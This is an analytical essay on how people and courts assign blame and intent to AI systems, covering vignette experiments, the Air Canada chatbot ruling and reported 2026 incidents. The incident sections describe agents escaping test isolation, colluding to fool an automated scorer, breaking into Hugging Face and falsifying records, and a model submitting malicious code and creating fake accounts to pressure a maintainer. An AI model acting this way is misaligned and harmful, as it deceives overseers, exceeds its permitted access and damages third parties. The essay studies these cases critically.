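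Those answers combine the mental ability to choose with freedom from coercion by other people. Brown University (2014) describes two experiments in which Monroe, Kyle Dillon and Malle examined how both relate to blame. In the first, 197 people each read about one of five characters: an ordinary human, a human whose thoughts could not control his actions, a cyborg with a human brain in a mechanical body, an artificial intelligence in a human body, and an advanced robot. They rated how much blame the character deserved for each of seven offences, then judged what it was capable of and whether it had a soul.

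Participants blamed the ordinary human and the cyborg most, and the human without self-control and the robot least. They generally thought that the human without self-control had a soul but no free will, and that the cyborg had free will but no soul. Judgments that a character could choose intentionally and was free from others' control best predicted whether participants credited it with free will and blamed it. According to Monroe's post, judgments about choice accounted for 41% of the variation in judgments of free will and 52% of the variation in blame, while judgments about souls accounted for 7% and 0%.

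The low blame for the robot is hard to interpret because, in the second experiment, with 124 people, Monroe, Dillon and Malle used the robot as their example of an agent with neither a soul nor the ability to choose. People might still blame a robot that could choose. They did not excuse the cyborg for having a mechanical body, but the cyborg had a human brain.

In *Holding Robots Responsible* (2019), Bigman, Waytz and colleagues proposed that engineers take autonomy to mean freedom from outside control, while ordinary people probably associate it more with mental capacities, such as being aware that an action is harmful, acting intentionally and being able to do otherwise. They expect people to hold robots more responsible as these capacities seem to grow, and to see more free will in robots whose programming is harder to understand, because predictable behaviour does not look free.

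They present this as a prediction and do not test it. It also conflicts less with Monroe's results than it first appears to, since his participants gave weight to both the ability to choose and freedom from others' control. A more serious problem is the claim that people see robots as capable of intentionality but probably not of desire. Bigman and colleagues define intentionality here as believing that an action will have a certain outcome, which is foresight. The company chairman foresaw the pollution, but most people denied that he had an intention to pollute. The claim therefore does not show that people credit robots with intentions in the ordinary sense.

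Some independent evidence suggests that mental capacities matter. Conscious Entities' *Feeling free* (2019) describes research by the philosopher Eddy Nahmias in which people were more willing to say robots had free will after learning the robots were conscious. Emotions mattered more than neutral thinking, perhaps because people believe a free agent has to care about what it chooses. In *Consciousness, free will, and moral responsibility*, Shepherd (2014) found that people put much more weight on whether an agent produced an action consciously than on whether the action fitted its lasting values.

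If people think free will requires feelings, a robot that nobody controls may still not seem free to them. Monroe, Brady and Malle (2016) argue that when people judge a particular wrongdoer, they draw on their beliefs about the wrongdoer's capacity for choice but not on their general beliefs about free will. If they are right, someone could deny that a robot has free will and still blame it for a choice it made.

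### Three versions of the bank hack

An experiment on how control affects blame should keep the machine the same and change only who decides what it does. Carro and Lagnado's second study comes fairly close to this. Just over fifty people read each of three versions of the story about Henry Brown and the AI system.

In the first version, Brown told the AI to make money by breaking into accounts at a particular bank, and it did, so the AI controlled only the execution. The second repeated the original story, in which he asked only for money and the AI also chose the means. In the third, Brown made no request and only told the AI about his political projects and his hopes of funding a campaign. The AI had come to value its own influence on society. It worked out that money would increase this influence and broke into the bank, so it chose both the goal and the means.

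Participants rated the AI and Brown separately, from 0 to 100. Their average ratings of blame were:

| Version | Blame for the AI | Blame for Brown |
|---|---|---|
| Brown chose the goal and the means | 47.4 | 86.7 |
| Brown chose the goal, the AI chose the means | 73.7 | 49.7 |
| The AI chose the goal and the means | 73.2 | 49.4 |

When the AI chose the means, blame for the AI rose by 26 points and blame for Brown fell by 37. Blame did not measurably change further when the AI also originated the goal. Ratings of how much each caused the losses followed a similar pattern. The AI's rating rose from 62 to 80 when it chose the means and was 78 when it also originated the goal, while Brown's fell from 82 to 51 and then was 48.

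The distinction between desire and intention suggests an explanation. In the second version, Brown had the desire for money, but the AI formed the intention to hack after comparing the options. Participants mostly blamed whichever of them had settled on the crime. In the third version, the AI also had a desire of its own, for influence, but participants blamed it no more than in the second, where it had already formed the intention. Carro and Lagnado offer a similar explanation, that people picked out the agent with "intention of the action", meaning the one that acted knowingly, purposefully and without external constraint.

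This is an interpretation of the stories, because participants were not asked what the AI wanted or intended. Carro and Lagnado did sort participants' written explanations into categories, and their definitions distinguish desires from intentions by the same three criteria that Malle and Knobe use. But they put intentions, desires and aims into a single category, so their counts cannot show which of the three a participant had in mind.

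The finding about goals is also less secure than the finding about means. With samples of this size, the data are compatible with the AI's blame rising by as much as 11 points, or falling by as much as 12, when it originates the goal. Brown's ratings in the third version are odd too. He only talked about his ambitions, yet he received as much blame as when he asked for quick money, so his rating may not be a sensitive measure of who supplied the goal. Participants also disagreed widely about him, with a standard deviation of 35 points, and some may have chosen the middle of the scale because they were unsure.

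### When the AI gives the orders

For their third study, Carro and Lagnado swapped the roles. In one version, a "rogue" AI instructed Brown to break into the bank and he did so without help. In the other, the AI told him only to generate money quickly, and he chose hacking. With the first two versions of the previous study, this gives blame ratings for a human and an AI in each of four roles:

| Role | Human | AI |
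|---|---|---|
| Hacks the bank on instructions | 87.1 | 47.5 |
| Hacks the bank by its own choice | 93.9 | 73.8 |
| Instructs the other to hack the bank | 86.8 | 57.3 |
| Tells the other only to make money | 49.7 | 25.9 |

People blamed the human more than the AI in every role. In the top two rows, following instructions instead of choosing the crime reduced the AI's blame by 26 points but the human's by only 7. Carro and Lagnado suggest that people expect a human to be able to refuse. If Brown carries out an order to rob a bank, he presumably shares the aim, whereas an AI may just be complying. They mention an earlier study in which both agents were human, and people generally considered the one who carried out the act more of a cause than the one who instigated it. This fits their suggestion, because both agents were free to refuse.

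This is probably the best evidence in the paper that perceived freedom matters, because the hacker did much the same thing each time. But ratings for the human hacker were close to the top of the scale, which leaves little room for differences. The original and swapped versions also used separately recruited participants, and those in the later study were about seven years older on average. The hackers had different partners too, and a malicious human may draw blame away from an AI more effectively than a rogue AI can draw it away from a human.

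The last row has a simpler explanation. People seldom need a chatbot to give them the idea of making money, so the AI's request seems to contribute little to Brown's crime. But when Brown makes the same request to a powerful AI, he starts something that might not otherwise have happened.

### The developer and the parts of the system

The first three studies left out the company that had built the AI. In a fourth, Carro and Lagnado added this developer and wrote the scenarios so that it was also at fault. In the version where Brown ordered the hack, the developer had run tests showing that the AI could identify banking systems and suggest ways to attack them, but released it anyway to beat its competitors. In the version where the AI chose to hack, the developer had not tested it properly, and Brown went grocery shopping while the AI was running.

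When Brown ordered the hack, participants blamed him most (87.5), then the developer (77.8) and then the AI (49.2). When the AI chose the means, they blamed the developer most (82.2), then the AI (68.5) and then Brown (36.4). They blamed the developer about as much whether or not the developer had seen the test results, although they thought a developer who had seen them was much better able to foresee the harm (80.8 against 61.7). Apparently, they blamed the developer who had not seen the results for failing to find out about the risk.

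The developer received slightly more blame in the version where the machine acted on its own initiative. This counts against one of the predictions in *Holding Robots Responsible*, where Bigman and colleagues argue that responsibility is often zero-sum, so owners and makers can escape blame by pointing to an autonomous machine. The results give no sign that the AI's autonomy protected the developer. However, the comparison is not clean, because the developer's fault also differed between the versions and only one had a malicious user to share the blame.

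The developer's presence reduced Brown's blame. In the version where he only asked for money, he was blamed 13 points less than in the second study, which had no developer (p = 0.044), even though he had now also left the AI unsupervised. The AI's blame did not change significantly. Carro and Lagnado conclude that adding a person to the story affects judgments only of other people.

They also say that their results run counter to the responsibility gap. That goes too far, because this developer was at fault in both versions. A better test would describe a developer that had tested the system carefully and found no problems. If people blamed that developer too, they would be denying that the gap exists, but philosophers could still reply that the blame was mistaken.

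In the fifth study, the AI had two parts. A language model interpreted Brown's request and worked out the steps, and an "agentic tool" obtained users' credentials and transferred the money. When Brown ordered the hack, participants blamed the two parts almost equally (48.1 for the language model and 49.7 for the tool). When he only asked for money, they blamed the tool more than the language model (79.3 for the tool and 69.9 for the language model, p = 0.039).

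That is a problem for the view that blame follows intention. On that view, the language model should have received more of the blame, because it did the planning and directed the tool. Carro and Lagnado think that when both agents are of the same kind, people focus on the one closer to the harm. The wording may also have mattered, because participants read that the tool acted "autonomously" but did not read this about the language model. In the same story, the final decision to hack is attributed to "the AI" as a whole, so it is unclear which part made it.

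Splitting the AI into a language model and a tool also reduced Brown's blame, from 49.7 in the second study to 28.2, although his request was the same. Carro and Lagnado compare this to cases where several people each do enough to cause an outcome and each therefore seems less responsible. The comparison does not fit very well, because the language model and the tool did different jobs and neither would have emptied the accounts alone. Perhaps the technical description made the machine more prominent and Brown less so. Either way, describing a system differently can apparently affect a user's blame more than adding a negligent company does.

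### A user who orders a crime

The main comparison in these studies is flawed because it changes Brown's own guilt as well as the AI's control. In the version where the AI only follows orders, Brown is a criminal who tells it to break into a bank, and the text calls him "a malicious user". In the other versions he is just "a user".

This flaw makes the fall in Brown's blame nearly useless as evidence about autonomy. People would blame a man who orders a bank robbery more than one who asks for money, whatever they thought about the robber's freedom. The rise in the AI's blame is better evidence, since the AI breaks into the bank in every version. But participants rated Brown and the AI together, so the AI may have looked better by comparison when Brown was malicious.

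Meier, Wylie and Laham (2025), in *Who's to Blame*, support that worry. In three studies with 628 people in all, they described accidents and other harms in driving, medicine and war. A human and a machine, each acting autonomously, had both contributed to the harm. In the first two studies, people blamed an agent more if it had violated a norm, and this effect was about the same for humans and machines. In the third, the more people blamed one agent, the less they blamed the other.

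Together these two findings could explain the bank-hacking results without reference to autonomy. Brown violates a norm only when he orders the hack, so people blame him most in that case. The AI violates a norm in every case, but people blame it less when a guilty human shares the blame.

Two other results from Carro and Lagnado suggest that this is not the whole explanation. If a guilty partner takes blame away from the hacker, the rogue AI should have taken a lot of blame from Brown when it ordered him to break into the bank, but his blame was only 7 points lower than when he chose the crime himself. And if any guilty human takes blame away from an AI, adding a negligent developer should have lowered the AI's blame, but it did not do so significantly in either version. People therefore probably blame an AI less for following orders partly because they think it had less freedom. But a malicious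 user may still take blame away from an AI even if a negligent developer does not.

An experiment could separate the two explanations by varying Brown's guilt and the AI's choice independently. In one new version, Brown would tell the AI to withdraw money from accounts he wrongly believes are his own, and the AI would know they aren't but obey anyway. In the other, he would tell the AI to steal some money and let it decide how. If blame depends on control, people should blame the AI more in the second version, despite Brown's bad intentions. If people mainly shift blame to whoever else is guilty, they should blame the AI more in the first.

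Even that would not isolate control completely, because the existing stories also describe the AI's thinking differently. Participants read about the AI weighing options and deciding when it chooses the means, but only about the technical steps when it follows orders. The stories that give the AI more freedom therefore also portray it as having more of a mind, as someone who agreed with Bigman and colleagues would point out. Describing the AI's deliberation, for example about which security hole to use, at equal length in each version would remove this difference.

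Carro and Lagnado also consider an explanation based on predictability. A machine that reliably does what it is told transmits its user's action, as a rifle does. The link between the instruction "generate money quickly" and a bank robbery is much weaker, so Brown seems less of a cause. Participants did think he was far less able to foresee the losses when the AI chose the means (42 against 81). This explains Brown's ratings well but the AI's less well, because when a device behaves unpredictably, people usually blame its manufacturer more, not the device.

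### Supervised and autonomous machines

Other researchers have varied control without making the human a criminal. NC State University describes a study in which people read about errors involving a robot and a human. When they learned that the robot was autonomous and the human was only monitoring it, they usually blamed the robot. *The Conflict Between People's Urge to Punish AI and Legal Systems* (Lima, Cha and colleagues, 2021) reports that an early experiment, *Who Should I Blame* (Kim and Hinds, 2006), also found that people hold autonomous robots more responsible. So autonomy shifts blame toward the machine even when the user is not malicious.

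Its size may do so. Lima and colleagues asked 3,315 Americans about harm in medicine or war that would normally be a legal offence. Each participant read about an AI program, a robot or a human who was either "completely autonomous" or "supervised by a human", then rated from 0 to 3 how responsible the agent was and how much punishment it deserved.

Participants held autonomous agents more responsible than supervised ones, but autonomy accounted for only about 1% of the variation once the type of agent was set aside. The type of agent accounted for 35%. The average responsibility score was 1.48 for machines and 2.34 for humans. Punishment scores were similar, averaging 1.42 for machines and 2.41 for humans, although the type of agent accounted for less of the variation (16%).

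In Lima and colleagues' study, the effect of autonomy on responsibility was about 0.2 standard deviations. In Carro and Lagnado's bank-hacking study, the AI's blame rose by almost 0.9 standard deviations when it chose the means. The malicious user in the second study may explain part of this gap, but the experiments also varied different things. Lima and colleagues changed a short phrase about oversight, and a supervised machine may still make decisions, as a supervised doctor still decides how to treat a patient. Carro and Lagnado changed who had the idea of committing the crime, so it is not surprising that their change had a larger effect.

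The same difference may resolve another apparent conflict. In the large survey, supervision reduced responsibility by about the same amount for machines and humans, but in the bank-hacking studies, instructions reduced blame much more for the AI than for the human. A surgeon or a program can still make decisions while being supervised. Orders raise the question of whether the agent could have refused, and people seem to think that humans and machines differ in their ability to refuse.

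The 35% figure may be somewhat too high, because participants who judged machines answered questions before reading the story about whether punishing a machine would achieve anything and whether machines should own property. Those who judged a human went straight to the story. The extra questions may well have made people more sceptical about holding machines responsible, though they are unlikely to account for such a large difference.

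This survey is harder to reconcile with Meier and colleagues, who conclude that people hold autonomous machines to the same moral standards as humans. Their participants considered a human and a machine in the same story, often with one clearly at fault, which probably encouraged them to compare conduct. The survey's participants saw one main agent and had to decide how responsible that kind of agent could be. The findings may also conflict less than the summaries suggest, because machines could receive less blame overall even if violating a norm adds the same amount of blame for humans and machines. But Meier and colleagues also say that blame depended on the violation and not the agent's identity. That conflicts with the role-swap results, in which a human who chose to hack the bank received 20 points more blame than an AI that did the same.

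The survey also asked how responsible other people and organisations connected with the machine were. Participants held the supervisor more responsible when the machine was supervised than when it was autonomous, but they held everyone else, including the manufacturer, more responsible when it was autonomous. This is consistent with the developer's ratings in the bank-hacking study, and it suggests that the fear of companies using their machines to avoid responsibility is more justified for companies that use AI than for those that build it.

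### The wish to punish a machine

The punishment score of 1.42 out of 3 is far below the human figure, but it is surprising that it isn't closer to zero, since participants doubted that punishing a machine would work. On scales from −2 to 2, they disagreed that it would satisfy the demand for retribution (−0.89) or deter the machine from future offences (−0.75). They also opposed letting machines own assets (−0.96) or have physical independence (−0.55). A machine without assets cannot pay compensation, and it is hard to imagine what a criminal sentence would consist of for a machine with no physical independence.

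Lima and colleagues see a contradiction here, which they connect with what the philosopher John Danaher calls the retribution gap. People who see serious harm look for a guilty party to punish, but a machine cannot deserve punishment, so their wish to punish has no proper target. Some philosophers reply that people can learn to control this wish. Others say it would matter only if it began to undermine legal or political institutions.

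Some of the contradiction may come from averaging over different people. Answers about punishment varied widely (the standard deviation was 1.28 on a scale 3 points long), and many participants assigned no punishment at all. Participants wanted to punish a machine more if they expected punishment to deter it (r = 0.34) or to serve as retribution (r = 0.28), so many individuals may have been fairly consistent. But these correlations are modest, and Lima and colleagues report that most participants wanted to punish the machine even though they did not expect punishment to achieve either aim.

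Participants thought that machines could learn from their mistakes (0.55), but those who believed this more strongly did not want more punishment (r = −0.02). This suggests that when people speak of punishing a machine, they do not just mean something milder, such as switching it off or retraining it. They may instead have wanted to express disapproval of what had happened, or to show other people that it was wrong, but the survey did not ask about either.

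People also seem willing to punish machines without attributing much of a mind to them. Survey participants rated machines' awareness of what they had done at 0.54 out of 3, compared with 1.92 for humans. Knowledge mattered a great deal in the fertiliser experiments, but those stories stated what the robot knew, while survey participants had to judge this for themselves. A person can think that awareness makes an offence worse and still want to punish a machine that probably had very little of it.

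### Responsibility without control

The hardest result to reconcile with an emphasis on control comes from a study of an AI that only gives warnings. *Intelligence brings responsibility* (Longin, Bahrami and Deroy, 2023) described a car whose AI warning system either speaks or makes the steering wheel vibrate, while the driver does all the steering and braking. The system was either active or inactive, and the car either crashed or avoided the crash. The 746 participants rated how far they agreed that the AI and the driver were responsible, from −100 to 100.

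After a crash, the AI's responsibility rating was 47 points higher if it had been active, and the driver's was 28 points lower. When the car avoided the crash, the AI's rating was 137 points higher and the driver's 43 points lower. Yet participants firmly agreed that the AI was a tool. Whether the AI spoke or vibrated made no difference, so a humanlike voice cannot explain the result. In a follow-up, 194 people read the crash stories with an ordinary warning device in place of the AI, and they did not rate the device as more responsible when it was active. Longin and colleagues conclude that people share out responsibility as soon as AI is involved, even if they regard it as a mere instrument.

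The result for crashes is weaker than this suggests. The inactive AI's average rating was 143 points below the driver's. The driver's rating could not exceed 100, so the AI's was at most −43. Being active added 47 points, which brings the AI's rating to 4 at most. So participants disagreed less strongly that the AI was responsible for the crash when it was active, but on average they still did not really agree.

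It is also uncertain whether the AI relieved the driver of responsibility. The driver's rating fell by 28 points with the AI and by 17 points with the ordinary device. Longin and colleagues treat the 17-point fall as statistically insignificant, but it is not clearly different from the 28-point fall.

The AI's credit for avoiding a crash is much more substantial, since the active AI scored slightly higher than the driver. Longin and colleagues compare this with Stuart and Kneer's finding that people blamed a robot less when its action hurt someone. A simpler explanation is that the warning system did its job whether or not the driver crashed. The warning helped if the driver braked in time, and a driver who crashed anyway was mostly at fault. People would then be judging the AI by whether it did what it should, which is close to what Meier and colleagues found.

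This still leaves a conflict with the bank-hacking studies, where how much people blamed the AI depended heavily on whether it had chosen the means. The word "responsible" may explain part of the conflict, because people also use it to mean only that something helped cause an outcome, as a warning that prevents a crash does. But the pattern was the same when participants rated praise and blame instead. A more important reason may be that a machine needs much less to get credit for a useful warning than to be blamed for a bank robbery. People can praise a guide dog for stopping its owner at the kerb, but few would say that it could commit a crime.

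## Incidents and court cases

Participants in vignette experiments answer a researcher's questions. When a real system causes harm, the people involved describe it in their own words, and money or reputations may depend on what they say. Reports, complaints and court judgments therefore show which concepts people apply to a machine and whether applying them changes who pays. They cannot show how common such views are, because most people who get bad advice from a chatbot never go to court, companies can settle before a ruling, and lawyers argue whatever helps their side. The documents also differ in evidential weight, since a complaint contains allegations, a judgment contains findings, and an incident report depends on what the company let investigators see.

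### A chatbot's advice on bereavement fares

In November 2022 Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, and Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. The chatbot answered that passengers who had already travelled could still apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but it also linked to a page with the opposite rule. Moffatt bought two flights and applied in time. The airline refused the refund, although an employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words".

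British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims, decided the dispute in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). Air Canada argued, without explaining why, that it could not be liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including the chatbot. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, took the airline to be suggesting that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", and called this "a remarkable submission". The appeal to the chatbot's autonomy was therefore Rivers's interpretation of the airline's argument.

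Rivers rejected the airline's argument because the chatbot was "still just a part of Air Canada's website", and the airline was responsible for everything there. Moffatt had to prove negligent misrepresentation, which requires a duty of care, a misleading statement, a lack of reasonable care, reasonable reliance and a resulting loss. None of these elements depends on whether the chatbot knew the fare rules or meant to mislead anyone. Rivers found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and that customers had no reason to check one part of its website against another. He awarded $650.88 in damages, or $812.02 with interest and fees.

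The argument would probably have failed even if Rivers had thought the chatbot was more than a web page, because it also covered human representatives, and companies are generally liable for what their staff tell customers. Gervais and Nay argue in *The Phantom Agent* (2026) that greater autonomy normally shifts risk towards the principal, who chose to delegate the work and usually understands the agent's limits better than outsiders do. To escape liability, the airline needed the chatbot to be able to owe Moffatt money itself. Freedom from control does not give it that ability, just as a stray dog cannot be sued even though nobody controls it.

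Rivers also reached his decision without learning how the chatbot worked, including whether it composed its answer or retrieved a stored one, because Air Canada gave no information about it. Autonomy made no difference to his decision, whereas participants in the survey by Lima and colleagues held autonomous machines slightly more responsible than supervised ones. These results are compatible because Rivers had to decide who should pay, while the participants were judging how responsible the machine was. The decision is a weak precedent because Air Canada presented very little evidence, and a better-prepared company might at least produce the contract terms it relies on.

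### Inferring a motive for the Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, agents running on OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI was testing the agents' cybersecurity skills and meant to keep them isolated from one another. About 1,200 of them found a way to communicate, and about 700 joined the attack. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt examined some 1,300 records of the agents' actions and written reasoning in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, a safety research group.

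The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports OpenAI's early account that the agents broke in to steal solutions to the test. Wijk and colleagues concluded instead that the agents mainly wanted to find out how the automated scorer worked so that they could trick it. The test had unintentionally given many agents tasks that were impossible to complete as instructed. Many of these agents were already confident of this, so a stolen solution would have been of little use to them. The attack also grew out of the agents' earlier joint efforts to fool the scorer. In a summary, Greenblatt (2026) reports that learning about the scorer was the most common reason in the agents' written reasoning. Other reasons included finding solutions to particular tasks and obtaining credentials that the group could share.

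In ordinary terms, the agents wanted to pass the test and intended to join the attack as a means of doing so. Their records fit the folk criteria for intention quite well. They wrote about their own actions and gave reasons for joining, even though they recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their assigned tasks. A human intruder who left such notes would have trouble denying that the break-in was intentional. Some agents even risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the group in the wider effort to fool the scorer, which looks like commitment.

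The inference is less secure for these agents. They had deliberately falsified entries in about 7% of the records, although the falsified entries that the investigators found were obvious small tests. The records also held far too much text for three people to read, so the investigators had GPT-5.6 Sol analyse most of it. Agents running on the same model had taken part in the attack. Wijk and colleagues warn that the model often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about, and in one case its write-up did not make clear that an action was malicious and deceptive. The way the attack ended is also inconclusive. The agents' interest in Hugging Face fell after the attack had revealed little about the scorer, as Wijk and colleagues' account would predict, but many of the agents' runs ended at the same time for unknown reasons.

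It is also unclear how far each agent acted on its own initiative. No human directed the attack, but the agents gave one another assignments. Of 30 randomly sampled agents, 9 had at some point received work traceable to a single coordinator. Wijk and colleagues say that agents may have taken such requests as instructions, and one researcher pointed out that they had been trained to collaborate in certain cases. An agent could therefore have been free from human control while following another agent's orders.

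Agents could refuse, but apparently few did. Of 533 agents that had been communicating for some hours before the attack began, over 90% joined in. A forum discussion of the report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, cites an agent that declined because it considered the activity malicious. One reader asked for its name so that people could honour "virtuous agents". The reader may have been half joking, and one comment doesn't show how many people would agree, but it is an example of someone praising a machine outside an experiment.

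### Running the scenario again

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, describes another incident from July 2026 in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026). During a security test, Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and made fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute says no harm resulted. Anthropic called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty" in *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (October 2026).

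The episode alone does not show whether the model took the maintainer for a fictional character. If it did, it meant to deceive a character in an exercise, much as a player means to shoot an opponent in a video game. To test this, the institute replayed the scenario and told the model that the target was a real, unrelated person. This should have made attacks less frequent if a mistake about the target had caused the original one, but the rate did not fall. When asked separately, the model often answered that attacking would be harmful. Replays also measure how often the model attacks, which helps to distinguish a regular tendency from a fluke.

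No court can rerun a human defendant's actions in this way. The method resembles the behavioural test of intention that Ward and colleagues propose. One limit is that the model may not have believed what it was told, a worry that also applies to newer Claude models, which attacked less but more often said they were being tested. Another is that the model's answer to a separate question shows it could recognise the harm, but not that it took the harm into account when it attacked. A replay is better evidence of what a model tends to do than of what it intended on one occasion.

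Wijk and colleagues could not use this method on the main model in the Hugging Face attack, because OpenAI had deactivated it after the incident. They had to rely on the records.

### A lawsuit that needs no motive

California sued OpenAI over the break-in on 16 November 2026. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, wants a judge to make the company change its practices and give up any profits from them. The Attorney General of California's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the break-in "OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face" and says that talk of "rogue" AI evokes science fiction. It alleges that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight.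 It also alleges that OpenAI deliberately left out or removed safeguards during testing and, by OpenAI's own account, learned of the attack only when Hugging Face reported it.

If this is right, it hardly matters whether the agents wanted solutions or information about the scorer, because adequate safeguards should have stopped them either way.

The state does use mental language about the models. Boone quotes Bonta as writing that they "cheat on tasks" and "attempt to deceive monitors". But these phrases describe a hazard that OpenAI allegedly knew about. They serve the same purpose as evidence that a dog has bitten someone before, which helps show that the owner knew the dog was dangerous. Gervais and Nay similarly point out that the law holds keepers liable for animals with known dangerous tendencies without attributing a guilty mind to the animal. They add that AI systems, unlike animals,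 have designers whose choices a court can examine.

The complaint alleges both that the models "do not behave predictably" and that the attack was foreseeable. These claims are consistent because a company can foresee a kind of harm without foreseeing who will be harmed or when, as critics of the responsibility gap point out.

OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit seems to single out the company over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. He also said that OpenAI had strengthened its safeguards and published detailed reports. Pusateri did not hold the machine responsible, whereas Air Canada, as Rivers read its argument, did. His reply may even help the state argue foreseeability, since OpenAI could presumably anticipate a problem that the whole industry had identified. But it could also help OpenAI argue that its precautions were reasonable by industry standards.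 The state's claims are so far only allegations.

### Mens rea and the ordinary concept of intention

The mental states that matter in criminal law do not correspond exactly to folk concepts. Gervais and Nay describe the four categories of culpability in the Model Penal Code, an influential American model for criminal statutes. The developer of the AI in the bank story could fall into any of the four.

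| Category | What it requires | The developer in the bank story |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Aiming at the result | Wants the system to steal |
| Knowledge | Being practically certain of the result | Has another aim but is sure that the system will steal |
| Recklessness | Consciously disregarding a substantial and unjustifiable risk | Knows that the system may well steal and releases it anyway |
| Negligence | Failing to notice a risk that a reasonable person would notice | Never considers the possibility |

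Only purpose comes close to what people ordinarily call intention, since it combines a desire with an action chosen to satisfy it. Knowledge and recklessness depend on what the person believed, and negligence does not require awareness of the risk. Malle and Nelson object to treating foreseen results as intended, and cite examples from English and Australian law. In 1986 the English judge Lord Lane said that if a man realises that death or serious harm is practically inevitable, the inference that he intended it may be irresistible, "however little he may have desired" it. Under Australian law, a person intends a result if they are aware that it will occur in the ordinary course of events. Malle and Nelson also cite a count of 78 different mental states in American federal statutes.

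The distinction between recklessness and negligence would matter in a criminal case over an incident like the one at Hugging Face. California's complaint alleges that OpenAI "ignored or missed" signs that its agents had escaped, without specifying which. A company may be reckless if it saw such signs and ignored them, but it is at most negligent if it missed them.

Malle and Nelson also criticise the doctrine of transferred intent. If someone tries to kill one person and accidentally kills another, American courts may treat the intent to kill the first as an intent to kill the second. Malle and Nelson argue that intentions cannot be transferred. They would charge the attempted murder and the accidental killing separately, which still allows a harsh sentence. They want the law to use "intention" in its ordinary sense and to give any new concept a new name. They think terms such as "recklessness"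 probably cause little confusion, because jurors have no competing everyday concept. New names would help in cases about AI, where people already disagree about what "intention" means.

Anger about a harmful result can also make the act look more intentional, so Malle and Nelson suggest that different people should judge intent and blame. They tried this in a pilot with 14 people, using stories about a man who fires at a target to win $100 and hits it by luck. On scales from 0 to 7, people who judged only blame gave an average of 1.6 when the target was a bull's-eye and 4.4 when it was a horse. People who judged only how intentional the shot was gave almost identical ratings (2.3 and 2.4). The sample is tiny, but separating the two judgments seems sensible for AI incidents. The METR investigation happened to do something similar. Its agreement with OpenAI excluded the effectiveness of safeguards,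 so the investigators described the agents' reasons without ruling on the company's fault.

### Treating machine intent as a fiction

Gervais and Nay would extend the legal concept of intent to machines. They argue that intent in law has never depended only on a person's inner state. In the American contract case *Lucy v. Zehmer*, a man signed an agreement to sell his farm and later said that he had been joking. The court judged his intent by how his words and conduct reasonably appeared to the buyer, and it enforced the sale. American statutes also recognise contracts that "electronic agents" make without human review, and the company's decision to deploy the system supplies the necessary intent. Courts also convict corporations, which have no minds, by attributing employees' mental states to them.

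On this view, courts can treat a machine's actions as intentional for a particular legal purpose, and hold the people or companies behind it responsible, without saying that it has a mind. Gervais and Nay list five factors for courts to consider: the system's autonomy, how persistently it pursues a goal, whether its design leads people to rely on it, how opaque it is, and how risky its setting is. A system might meet the standard in a civil case but not in a criminal one.

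The fiction is most useful where a legal rule requires a guilty state of mind. Suppose a company's sales agent tells a buyer that a rival has offered more, when no rival exists. If the agent is a human employee, the buyer could accuse the company of fraud. If the agent is an AI, perhaps nobody at the company knew the statement was false, and without the fiction the company might avoid the same claim. The example is realistic, as Gervais and Nay ran 100 simulated negotiations between AI agents and found that the agents regularly made up budget limits and cost constraints without being told to.

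In another experiment, an agent had to build a small web service while various things went wrong. It never switched to a different goal in 50 trials, even when it gave up. Gervais and Nay see this as the kind of persistence from which courts infer purpose. But nothing in the task pushed the agent towards another goal, whereas models in studies of goal drift often faced such pressure and sometimes changed goals. An AI coding tool designed, ran and initially evaluated both experiments with little human guidance, so they should be repeated before a court relies on them.

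One objection to the fiction is that it effectively makes the machine a legal person. Gervais and Nay answer that their approach gives the machine no rights or duties and leaves responsibility with its principal. That seems legally right, but jurors who hear that an AI acted "intentionally" may still take the word literally and blame the company less. Malle and Nelson would advise using a different word.

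The comparison with corporations also has a weakness. When a court attributes knowledge to a company, some employee usually had at least part of that knowledge, but with an autonomous agent, the company may be answering for a purpose that no human had. Some of the five factors also have little to do with intention. Opacity, for example, may be a good reason to make a company explain itself or pay, but a system that acted at random would also be opaque.

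Gervais and Nay themselves reject the fiction for criminal guilt, because punishment presupposes someone it makes sense to blame. They ask instead whether the people who deployed the system were reckless. As evidence accumulates that agents pursue goals in unexpected ways, developers will find it harder to claim they were unaware of the risk. A developer who doesn't test a system to avoid finding out may count as wilfully blind, which the law can treat as equivalent to knowledge. Gervais and Nay also suggest making it an offence to deploy a system in a way that creates certain risks, even if no harm follows.

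It is hard to decide how specific a developer's awareness of risk must be for a deployment to count as reckless. Nearly everyone who deploys an agent knows that it may behave unexpectedly, so if that knowledge were enough, almost any deployment that ended badly would be reckless. Gervais and Nay deny that every deployment is reckless and focus on high-risk fields such as finance and healthcare. A court would still need evidence that the developer knew about something closer to the actual danger, such as earlier escapes from a test.

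### Judging conduct instead of intent

The legal scholars Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin, whom Gervais and Nay cite, describe AI programs as risky agents without intentions. They say the law can either ascribe intentions to these programs or hold people to an objective standard, usually that of reasonable behaviour. The second approach avoids disputes about machine minds and keeps attention on people and companies that can change what they do. Rivers followed it when he asked whether Air Canada had taken reasonable care.

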